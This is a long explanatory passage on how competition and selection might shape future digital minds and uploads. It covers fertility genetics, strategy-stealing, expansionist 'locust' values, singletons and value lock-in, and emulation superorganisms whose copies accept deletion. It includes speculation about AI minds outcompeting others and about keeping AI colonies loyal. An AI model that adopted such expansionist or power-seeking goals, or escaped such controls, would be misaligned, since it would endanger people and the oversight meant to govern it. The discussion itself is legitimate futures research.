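Humans are the only creatures we know of that understand natural selection, and many now choose to have fewer children than they could support. Bostrom says our species is in "evolutionary disequilibrium" because our inherited dispositions do not fit present conditions. If technology and society stayed as they are now, he would expect selection to make them fit. People might come to want reproductive success directly, as Hanson predicts. Or they might develop a strong instinctive aversion to birth control, which would raise the birth rate without anyone wanting more descendants. Beliefs that favour large families might also spread through culture before genes changed.

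Bostrom uses the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, as an example of how culture can affect fertility. Citing a 1953 study, he reports that the average Hutterite woman had nine children. The Hutterites oppose all birth control and see high fertility as a sign of divine blessing, and their numbers have grown as a result. Their beliefs help them multiply, but those beliefs are about God, not about gaining a share of the future population.

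Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that smaller families in a modern post-industrial society gave descendants a higher social position but led to fewer descendants in the long run. This casts doubt on the idea that having a small family is a subtler way of pursuing reproductive success, in which giving each child a better start in life leads to more grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

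Some evidence suggests that selection has begun to act on the desire for children. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews studies of fertility's heritability, which is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Among Danish women, this share was close to zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. A plausible explanation is that differences in how much people wanted children had little effect until they could easily avoid having them. US research found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for desired, ideal and expected family size. But genes could also affect fertility through conscientiousness, the ability to attract a partner or the biology of conception, and Collins and Page take no position on which of these matters most.

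### Will birth rates recover?

If children inherit some of their parents' tendency to have large families, low birth rates might eventually rise again. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) presents a model in which people inherit a preference about family size from their parents but can pick up a lifestyle from anyone. When a small-family lifestyle first appears, it spreads quickly among people who were already inclined towards it, and fertility falls. People who prefer large families even when they know of the alternative then have more children than everyone else, and average fertility rises.

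*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a scenario in which 80% of the population starts out preferring low fertility. High fertility still prevails if children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that encourage small families keep appearing.

Collins and Page applied similar reasoning to world population forecasts. The United Nations assumed that once a country had completed its transition to low fertility, its birth rate would hover around a long-term average. They replaced this with a standard equation for the change in an inherited trait over one generation:

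change in fertility = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in, counted in children. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three, so f is 2. Three quarters of the children grow up in the larger families, so θ is 2.5. If h² is 0.3, women in the next generation will have an average of 2.15 children.

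Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is always one more than f. With their chosen heritability of 0.3, fertility in low-fertility countries therefore rises by 0.3 children each 30-year generation. They forecast a world average of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without inheritance, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

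Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that in this model fertility rises continually once a country has completed the transition, but it had not done so in developed countries over the previous half century. They also point out that a group can have more children than its neighbours and still have too few to replace itself. In all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied, the number of children women had by age 30 fell from earlier to later cohorts born between 1950 and 1989. In India it fell in all 16 groups they examined, including those with the highest fertility.

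Even a group that has more than enough children to replace itself will shrink if too many of them leave. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in a high-fertility group, and p the share of those daughters who keep their mothers' habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only when

p × F > 1

If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, at least 83.3% of those daughters must also be high-fertility for the group to maintain its size. Arenberg and colleagues also consider a case in which people can move between the high- and low-fertility groups in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% stay high-fertility, and low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25% become high-fertility. If these rates continue, the high-fertility group eventually makes up about three quarters of the population, but the population as a whole still shrinks by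 about 1.3% per generation.

The Hutterites of 1953 could have lost many of their children to other ways of life and still grown. Nine children means about four and a half daughters, and if all of them survived to have families of their own, the group could have kept growing as long as more than 22% stayed and followed the same customs. Religious communities in general can lose a smaller share before they stop growing. Arenberg and colleagues report that completed fertility among religious American women fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, with a similar proportional fall among other women. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

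Evidence on how strongly family size runs in families is mixed. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found it stable or growing. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* covers 40 developing countries in the second half of the twentieth century, and its findings fit a theory in which changes in the mix of families first speed up the fall in fertility and later slow it. Arenberg and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that the overall effect has been small.

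An earlier working paper by Collins and Oliver Richards, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. But in 2022, Arenberg and colleagues reported that all the leading long-term projections showed world fertility continuing to fall. Geruso and Spears (2023) write that population scientists expect the world's population to begin shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

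Hanson expects selection to win eventually, but doubts that it will reverse the fall in birth rates soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection should be just about to do so now, when it did not reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or the last few centuries of falling fertility. In a reply, Collins or Page agreed that the question was open and needed more research on how culture and inheritance interact. The commenter added that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture could keep outweighing an effect that accumulates with every generation.

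### From birth rates to copying rates

In humans, culture has suppressed reproduction faster than selection could restore it, at least over several generations. But uploads can meet the condition p × F > 1 much more easily. An upload that copies itself once leaves two minds, so F is 2 for each round of copying. If all the minds keep running, the number of expansionists will grow as long as more than half of the minds they leave after each round are still expansionists.

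Copying errors are unlikely to stop uploads from passing on their desires. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could make mistakes negligible, and that technicians could check a copy against the original several times before running it. A copied upload starts with all its parent's desires and habits, whereas a child receives a shuffled half of each parent's genes and then spends years among other people.

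Later experience could still change the copies' values. Bostrom writes that minds could acquire values nobody planned by learning, gaining new abilities, exchanging modules or encountering unfamiliar ideas, and he worries that peaceful minds might become expansionist. But expansionist minds might also lose interest in expanding, just as people raised in large families have often chosen to have small families.

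The human precedent is less reassuring for uploads because they could reproduce much faster. Most of the fall in human birth rates took place within a few generations, too few for a modest reproductive advantage to have much effect. Among uploads that doubled every day, a few generations would pass in less than a week, and a lineage that was eager to copy itself could grow from 1% of the population to 99% in two weeks if nobody else copied themselves and hardware was available. To prevent this, a preference for keeping numbers low would have to spread at least as quickly. Software minds might manage this by sharing edits to their minds instead of persuading each other, but the eager copiers would have little reason to install an edit that made them stop.

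## Could minds with other values hold their own, or end the competition?

If the eager copiers refuse the edit and keep doubling, the mind that wants digits of pi could still keep up by doing the same and putting off its calculations until no rival could take its hardware. If this works, competition gives a mind that wants descendants no lasting advantage over one that wants digits. Otherwise, minds with other goals must stop the competition or accept a shrinking share of the world.

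### Gathering first and spending later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that minds with other values could hold their own. If one mind wanted to fill the universe with happy people and another wanted to fill it with copies of itself, the first would gather resources too, or join with others to stop its rival, and make people happy later. It would be foolish to start making people happy while its rival claimed every star. Any mind that cares about the far future has the same reasons to compete first, whatever it wants the future to contain.

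Christiano gives two explanations for why history doesn't look like this. Animals seldom plan far ahead, so selection worked through their immediate desires. Parents also pass on their values very unreliably. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because it can grow only by hiring people, and so its values drift back towards those of the population it hires from. Minds that planned over centuries and copied their values exactly would avoid both problems.

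Among such minds, Christiano expects selection to favour patience. Suppose two investors both earn 5% a year, but one reinvests everything and the other spends a fifth of the return. The patient investor's share of their combined wealth would grow from 1% to 99% in about 960 years, in the same way that a faster-copying lineage's share of a population grows. Christiano concludes that people's preferences about what happens to themselves will eventually lose their influence to preferences about the very long run. Minds that want a comfortable century or two would then be at a disadvantage. But a mind that wants to live for ever also has a long-range goal, and could be as patient as any altruist.

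Paul Christiano (2019) named the central idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that its holder can later put to any use. Humans don't have to work as well as machines for the assumption to hold, just as parents can hire a guard who is stronger than they are and use the guard's strength to serve their own values.

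The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too. An extra mark never hurts the player who made it, so both players would win, which is impossible.

Real competitors may not all have the same strategies available. According to *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, AIs and institutions are easier to build when they pursue goals whose success is easy to check, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around. Counting digits of pi, for example, is easier than agreeing on whether a forest is flourishing. The original argument also assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. In other games, a mind can gain influence by threatening to destroy things its rivals value.

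Humans might also steal strategies badly. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that people make mistakes about what they want and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that deferred to them would repeat their mistakes. Christiano agreed that people might use AI to damage a long-run future they did not understand or care about.

Even perfect patience would not settle which goals prevail. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models competing groups with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

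dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its members spread their values, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share rises whenever it spreads faster than average. Crawford sets the rate at 1 for people who care mainly about the near term, 1.5 for altruists who care about the far future, and 1.8 for fanatics who also care about the far future but want something terrible. Solving the equation gives these shares:

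| Time | Near-term people | Far-sighted altruists | Far-sighted fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 17.6% | 70.7% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The altruists overtake the near-term majority, as Christiano would predict, but the fanatics overtake the altruists. Crawford grants that no group is likely to keep a fixed lead forever. The altruists might reason better and make more allies, while the fanatics might recruit better in frightening times and seize power with fewer qualms. The altruists could easily copy the fanatics' recruiting methods, but using the same violence would mean giving up part of what made them altruists.

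### Minds that only want to expand

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that good values may have several handicaps in a competition. A mind that refuses to lie or steal competes with minds that do both. If it wants to protect fragile biological humans, its enemies can target them. If it cares what its successors value, it must use resources to check them, which a mind that doesn't care can use elsewhere. Careful reflection also takes time, which may matter in a race.

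Carlsmith's most extreme example is a mind with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose such a mind races the pi calculator across space, and that burning a whole galaxy would let either of them reach the next one 1% faster. The pi calculator wants the galaxy's matter for computers. If it copied the locust's tactic, it would get everywhere first but have no matter left to calculate with. The locust would lose nothing by burning the galaxy, because it has no other use for it.

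A 1% speed advantage matters most where minds compete for unclaimed territory. If two minds set out for the same galaxy from the same distance, the faster one arrives first. Without such competition, a mind that spreads 1% faster in every direction reaches only about 3% more space in a given time (1.01³ ≈ 1.03), which is a small gain for burning everything.

Carlsmith distinguishes this from a wasteful race that everybody would like to stop. The pi calculator and a paperclip maker might also use up galaxies, each for fear that the other would get ahead. Both would rather slow down and save the matter, so both would gain from a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it. The same is true of two countries in an arms race that would both prefer smaller arsenals. Better ways of making and checking promises could end such races, but they would not help with a locust, because it doesn't want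 to slow down. It might agree to a border if fighting would slow its growth, but no treaty could give it a reason to spare the matter on its own side.

Locust-like values are close to having reproduction as a fundamental goal. Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that our descendants will simply value having more descendants. Like the locust, they would be indifferent to digits, forests and everything else except as a means. But they would be less wasteful, since their descendants would need something to live on.

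Carlsmith acknowledges that he chose the locust because it was the hardest case, and it would cause no trouble if it never arose. But he suspects that selection pushes minds toward it. A mind that wants wealth or safety as a means to something else has to decide when it has enough. If it came to want them for their own sake, it could skip that decision and keep accumulating. Whenever this brought a small advantage, such minds would become more common, and survival or growth would turn from an instrumental goal into a final one. The advantage over a mind as patient as the one Christiano describes might be close to zero until that mind began to spend.

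The danger is smaller if minds can hold on to what they have. One reader who replied to Carlsmith put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would therefore lose about a fifth of the future's value. The argument is that attackers must use vast resources to cross enormous distances, so whoever reaches a star first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources. Others doubt this, partly because the most efficient computing structures might be too large to dodge an attack. Vacuum decay might also be possible. A small region of space would fall into a lower energy state, and the change would spread outwards, destroying everything in its path despite any border defence. A strong defence also wouldn't help anyone claim new territory, and Bostrom points out that even perfectly enforced property rights would leave the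 fastest expanders free to take whatever nobody yet owned.

### Friendship as a product of competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in December 2025 that fierce competition produced human beings and most of the values that people fear competition will destroy. Millidge therefore doubts that more competition must lead to a world of identical growth-maximisers.

Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same from place to place, yet no single type has replaced the rest. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it cannot be best at everything. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It might work against locusts too, since the more common they became, the more other minds would gain by specialising in fighting them.

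Plankton are varied but do not form friendships. Millidge explains friendship by arguing that groups whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours whatever holds such groups together. Affection keeps partners helping each other, anger at cheats deters cheating, and envy leads members to restrain anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Curiosity and play instead make animals explore. People later developed some of these drives into ideas such as fairness, honour and duty, and taught them to their children.

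If Millidge is right, competition can produce final goals that are not about survival or reproduction, such as wanting one's friends to be happy. Something similar could happen among artificial minds, but Millidge thinks it would require particular conditions.

The minds would need roughly equal power. If one mind has ten times the resources of each of a hundred others, any eleven of them can outmatch it, so it still has to bargain. If it has two hundred times as much, even all hundred together cannot restrain it. The minds would also need opportunities for mutual gain and ways to communicate and punish deceit.

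Another condition is that minds meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. Suppose two traders each get 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat gets 5 and the partner gets 0, and if both cheat, each gets 1. In a single deal, cheating pays better whatever the other trader does. Now suppose that after each deal there is a probability w that the two will meet again, and that each stays honest until the other cheats and never trusts a cheat afterwards. Staying honest is at least as good as cheating when

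3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which is true when w is at least 1/2. If w is 0.9, honesty brings an expected total of 30 and cheating brings 14.

This works even if neither trader likes the other, which Millidge regards as a serious difficulty. Humans cannot calculate the consequences of every theft or betrayal, so they rely on rules and feelings that usually give good results. Minds with enough computing power could work out each case separately, dealing honestly while w was above 1/2 and cheating as soon as it fell below. They might build a peaceful and productive society without caring about each other, and perhaps never find it worthwhile to betray anyone. Anybody too weak to reward or punish them would be in danger.

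Posthuman minds might fail to meet Millidge's conditions in other ways. If they could read each other's thoughts, deceit might become impossible, and values that exist to prevent it might fade. Two minds that each cared about a single thing would have less to trade than two people with many interests. Some minds might merge instead of trading.

Sincere values could still be an advantage. If two purely calculating traders expect to meet only once, both will cheat and get 1 each. If each could inspect the other's mind and confirm that it would be honest anyway, both could get 3. Bostrom's auditors might give this advantage to a mind that really valued its allies. But an unbreakable promise would bring the same benefit as affection, and might be easier to engineer. Competition has produced friendship among animals with similar strength, slow brains and few ways to prove their intentions, and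 it's hard to know how much of this would happen again among minds without those limits.

### When competition decides the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad. Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, although nobody had decided that humanity should farm.

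People today seem to have much more choice. Many countries restrict nuclear power, for instance, even though Assadi thinks this probably makes them less competitive. But he gives two reasons why such freedom may not last. First, populations could eventually outgrow their resources, as freely copying uploads would, leaving people too poor to ignore competition. Second, if technology eventually stopped advancing, even slight advantages would have time to spread. For now, technology changes too quickly for selection to weed out all the less competitive institutions, because a practice that works well in one century may be obsolete in the next.

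Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

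Someone who put each of these three at 50% would have to accept at least a 12.5% chance that competition decides the future. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 21% or less to bring this lower bound below 1%. Assadi assumes that humanity avoids extinction; without that assumption, the bound has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding it. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might exist and fail to control competition.

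Cooperation without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves.

Powers that might go to war have a harder problem. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of what they are disputing, but this would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Assadi discusses a proposal by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that rivals might jointly build robots to enforce their agreements, but each side would then have to trust the other's engineers. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that would seem to verify the dismantling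 of nuclear warheads but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material. Future technology might therefore help cheats as much as it helps honest partners.

Assadi's example of defence is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Groups of posthuman minds might compete as hard as everyone else until they had a similarly safe position, and then turn to what they really valued. This is Christiano's strategy with a definite date for the change, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. The minds that survive in each group will then be safe from those in the others, but they might have competed for so long that they no longer want anything else.

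### A singleton and locked-in values

Bostrom thinks that if competition leads to a terrible outcome by default, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

A smaller power would not be enough to end the competition. Suppose one country of uploads limits copying and subsidises leisure, and its neighbour does neither. The neighbour's economy grows faster, and eventually it can buy or conquer the first country. Selection now acts on countries instead of individuals. The first country might foresee this and abandon its policies long before anyone attacked.

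A singleton could try to stop dangerous kinds of mind from arising, but Bostrom considers this hopeless as a main strategy. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves as often as they could. New expansionists could also develop through learning or self-improvement, so the singleton would have to ban most experiments and keep society fixed.

Bostrom prefers changing which minds do best. Suppose expansionists grow by 10% in each generation and everyone else by 5%. A tax on expansionists that removed the extra 5% would keep each type's share constant, and a slightly higher tax would make the expansionists' share fall. Harmless minds could still reproduce, and useful ones could keep working even if nobody valued them for their own sake. But selection would continue, and might favour skill at avoiding the tax.

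Bostrom thinks a free market would probably not preserve playful, conscious beings by itself. Many minds might want such beings to exist in a million years, but each could reasonably think that its own contribution would make no difference. If they all kept their money, these beings could disappear even though almost everyone wanted them to survive.

Rulers have always found it hard to control the distant future, because they die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), explains how advanced AI could remove this obstacle. AI systems need not age, and keeping many identical copies could guard against accidents. They could preserve a detailed record of their goals with error-correcting codes and restore an earlier version of any system whose goals had drifted. If such systems ran the economy and enforced the law,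 the values of whoever first instructed them might last indefinitely, an outcome called value lock-in. Human rulers might achieve something similar if medicine let them live forever.

Bostrom also suggests a less rigid safeguard. A mind that planned to change itself could first make a copy and give it authority to reverse the change within a set time. The copy would judge the result by the values the mind had before the change.

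Distance would also make control difficult, because a message from the capital might take millions of years to reach a colony. Bostrom's solution is to build obedience to the basic laws into every colonist's goals and to require ever stricter checks on their successors, so that the chance of rebellion approaches zero. The risk per colony would have to fall faster than the number of colonies grows. If the number of new colonies doubled in each generation and the risk from each one halved, every generation would add the same amount of risk, and a rebellion would eventually be almost certain. If instead the first generation were one colony with a 1% risk, and the risk per colony fell by three quarters with each doubling, the expected number of rebellions would be 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or 0.02, however long expansion continued.

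A singleton would free individual minds from much of the pressure to survive and reproduce, but it would itself have to survive. Assadi notes that a world government could last a million years before breaking up and still have ruled for only a tiny part of Earth's habitable future. Competition among its successors could then undo its work. Anyone who wanted to end selection permanently would therefore have a strong instrumental reason to make one institution survive.

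### The price of control

A power that could control who may reproduce could do almost anything else. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable because its people would have no free country to compare it with. Such a state could also let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival. Carlsmith compares attempts to suppress dangerous competitors in advance to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

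Even a well-meaning singleton might decay. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age. When a firm rots, a competitor can replace it, but a world government would have no competitor. Value lock-in could make this worse by preserving the moral mistakes of the government's founders. If people in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

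Much depends on how much a singleton controls. One that only prohibited locusts and otherwise let minds live as they pleased would leave room for experiment and correction. But it would have to recognise locusts before they became too powerful, which might require inspecting a great many other minds.

Control could also leave a civilisation weak against outsiders. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem recurs whenever civilisations from different planets meet. If one had spent a billion years restraining its most competitive members and the other had not, the first might lose everything it had protected. Carlsmith thinks life is most likely too rare for any aliens to be within reach, but others expect an eventual meeting.

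Some kinds of restraint would be much riskier than others. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone settling space until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. If the nearest rival civilisation were a billion light-years away and both expanded at close to the speed of light, a delay of a million years would move their eventual border by only about half a million light-years. That is 0.1% of the distance each would otherwise have covered. A permanent ban on weapons would do almost no harm if defence were easy, but it could be fatal if attackers had the advantage.

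## Would copies give up their own survival for their group?

A group whose members will die for it can take risks and cut costs in ways its rivals cannot. Evolution has produced such members many times. When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, its barbed sting catches in the skin and the bee dies. *Queens stay, workers leave* describes termite soldiers and ant workers that burst and cover attackers with sticky secretions. Nobody has ever seen a queen do this, and a queen bee can reuse her smoother sting. Workers typically have no offspring, so their genes spread mainly through the queen's offspring.

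Ant pupae can't move, but infected ones may bring about their own deaths by signalling to adult workers. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, infected pupae with a deadly fungus and kept some alone and others with two adult workers. Infected worker pupae produced more of two chemicals on their surface, but only when adults were there to detect them. Adults respond by pulling the pupa out of its cocoon, biting it and disinfecting it, which kills the pupa and stops the fungus from spreading. When the researchers coated healthy pupae with an extract from the signalling ones, adults pulled more of those from their cocoons too. Infected queen pupae didn't signal, but they were also able to control the infection. The researchers' explanation is that worker pupae signal because they are closely related to the rest of the colony and have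 little reproduction of their own to lose.

### How reproducers become parts

In what biologists call a major transition, individuals that once lived independently form a group that becomes an individual itself. The standard examples in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) are the complex cell, which arose when one microbe engulfed another, the multicellular body and the insect colony. The complex cell formed from unrelated partners, while bodies and colonies formed from groups of relatives. After the transition, the parts can reproduce only as part of the whole. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026), selection then acts on the whole and no longer on the parts individually.

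A human liver cell has distant ancestors that lived alone, but its own line ends when the body dies. Other cells self-destruct at the right moment. For example, an embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die. If uploads went through a similar transition from living independently to being parts of a group, selection could favour a lineage that lasts and multiplies while its members care less and less about their own lives.

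### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a self-sacrificing trait will spread. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) states his rule as follows: natural selection makes a trait more common if and only if

rb − c > 0

Here c is the reproduction that the trait's bearer loses, b is the reproduction that others gain, and r is the relatedness between them. Full siblings usually have an r of 1/2, so selection favors a sacrifice for a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the bearer loses. Exact copies have an r of 1, so selection favors a sacrifice whenever the others gain more than the bearer loses.

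Suppose a tired copy of the mathematician's emulation would leave one further copy, on average, if it kept its hardware. If it accepts deletion, a fresher copy can use the hardware and leave 1.2. The rule gives 1 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so selection favours accepting deletion. Between siblings, the same sacrifice would give 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.4, so selection would act against it. Here c measures only lost reproduction, not how much the copy minds dying. If nobody is going to copy the tired emulation again anyway, c is close to zero, as it is for the worker ant, and almost any benefit is enough for selection to favour deletion.

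Copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. But Hamilton's rule applies to one trait at a time, so two copies with different jobs and friends could still have a relatedness (r) of 1 for their willingness to accept deletion. Two uploads without common ancestry would also count as related with respect to an edit they had both installed, if it made them recognise and help each other.

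If some copies lose the trait, relatedness depends on whom we compare them with. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022) gives the formula

R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

where Q is the chance that the helper and the mind it helps carry the same version of the trait, and Q̄ is the chance that two random members of the population do. Exact copies have a Q of 1, so R is 1 whatever the value of Q̄, unless the whole population is already the same. Now suppose that the copies have diverged and Q has fallen to 0.9:

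| Who else competes for the hardware | Q̄ | R | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unrelated minds | 0.1 | 0.89 | over 1.13 |
| An even mixture | 0.5 | 0.8 | over 1.25 |
| Mostly the same lineage | 0.8 | 0.5 | over 2 |
| Only the same lineage | 0.9 | 0 | no benefit is enough |

In the last row, the minds helped by a sacrifice are no more likely than their competitors to share the willingness to make it, so the willingness doesn't spread. Self-sacrifice can therefore evolve more easily in a lineage that competes with outsiders than in one that has already taken over the data centre. Once a lineage's members compete mainly with each other, those that put their own survival first may become more common.

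Hamilton's rule also works outside biology. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) reports that the rule always predicted correctly when altruism would evolve among simulated robots, even though their artificial genes broke several assumptions biologists usually make when applying it. Biologists still disagree about how much the rule explains, because in its most general form it is true of all natural selection. It predicts whether a willingness to die will spread, but doesn't explain how that willingness would arise in a mind.

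### Yeast that evolved into bodies

In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) observed the early steps of a major transition in laboratory yeast that normally lives as single cells. They started ten populations from genetically identical cells. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom 100 microlitres to fresh liquid, which favoured yeast that sank quickly. After a week they replaced the standing period with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and after 60 transfers snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters were 34% fitter than single cells under these conditions. Without selection for sinking, they seemed about 10% less fit, although that result was of borderline significance.

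Snowflake yeast grow in clusters because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* points out that this usually keeps each cluster genetically uniform, and so free of internal conflict, without any defence against cheats.

Ratcliff and colleagues then varied how long the clusters had to sink. After 35 more transfers, yeast given only five minutes sank 20% faster than yeast given 15 or 25. The five-minute group's clusters also grew to more than twice their ancestors' size before they reproduced, so selection was now changing the life cycle of whole clusters.

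Some cells also died in a way that helped the cluster. A dead cell makes a weak link where a branch can break off, which lets a large cluster release more offspring that are smaller and grow faster. As cell death became more common in one population, the offspring shrank from 40% of their parent's size at the fourteenth transfer to under 20% at the sixtieth. When the researchers used a chemical to raise the death rate in the earlier strain from 0.2% to 2.7%, its offspring also became smaller relative to their parents.

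Other scientists suggested that the cells were dying of toxic waste trapped inside large clusters. Pentz, Taylor and Ratcliff (2015), in *Apoptosis in snowflake yeast*, tested this by restoring the gene that lets cells separate. The single cells died at about the same rate as those in clusters, so crowding was not killing them.

In a longer experiment, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (*De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, 2023) selected for size over 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from around 100 cells to about 450,000. Its volume increased 20,000-fold, and it became visible to the naked eye. To check that the clusters had not formed from separate cells sticking together, the researchers grew red and green versions of one strain together. All 70 clusters they examined were a single colour.

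Groups that form when separate cells stick together have more trouble with cheats. Gulli, Herron and Ratcliff (2019), in *Evolution of altruistic cooperation among nascent multicellular organisms*, describe how snowflake yeast gathered into groups of thousands of clusters, using proteins that appeared only in strains where more than 2% of cells died. Clusters that contributed no protein could enjoy the same protection, and the arrangement was unstable. Pentz, Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues (2020) found that snowflake yeast exploited yeast that grouped by sticking together. According to *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, groups formed by sticking together have never evolved into bodies whose cells depend on one another as completely as those of animals and plants do. In this respect, copies of one upload would resemble a single snowflake cluster, while an alliance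 of different uploads would resemble a group of separate cells stuck together.

In the 2012 experiment, dying cells never made up more than 2% of any strain. A cluster that loses a cell needs food and time to grow another. Deleting an upload immediately frees its hardware for another copy, so a lineage of uploads could sacrifice a far larger share of its members.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would push emulations to form superorganisms, groups whose members readily sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks such groups of related emulations would have several advantages.

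People work much better at some times than at others. Technicians could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it was at its best. For each short job, they could start a copy from that moment and delete it when the job was done, so the hardware never ran a tired or bored mind. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a related trick, in which one emulation takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employers make a thousand copies, work them for 24 hours and delete them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9% of the emulations are at work at any moment.

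Superorganisms could also learn faster by trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, building the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest. They could test changes to the emulation software in the same way. Most changes would probably leave a mind impaired or mentally ill, but a few might improve it, and the improvements would accumulate. A group whose members objected to deletion would have to keep paying to run every failed copy.

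Loyalty would be easier to check, too. Testers could put copies of one saved mind through staged temptations and inspect their software directly. New experiences might later change a copy's values, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted and replaced by fresh copies before that happened. Any number of workers could then share the same motives and cooperate without courts or police. If a company's improved workers copied themselves freely, they would drive down their own wages and the company would earn little from the improvement. Loyal workers could agree not to do this, and the profits could pay for more research.

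Shulman doesn't think copies would need an inhuman psychology to give up their own survival for their group. Someone who agrees with Parfit about survival might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might dread death but care more about something else, like a soldier who dies for their country. An upload that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage such attitudes. If it cared equally about two future copies, it would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

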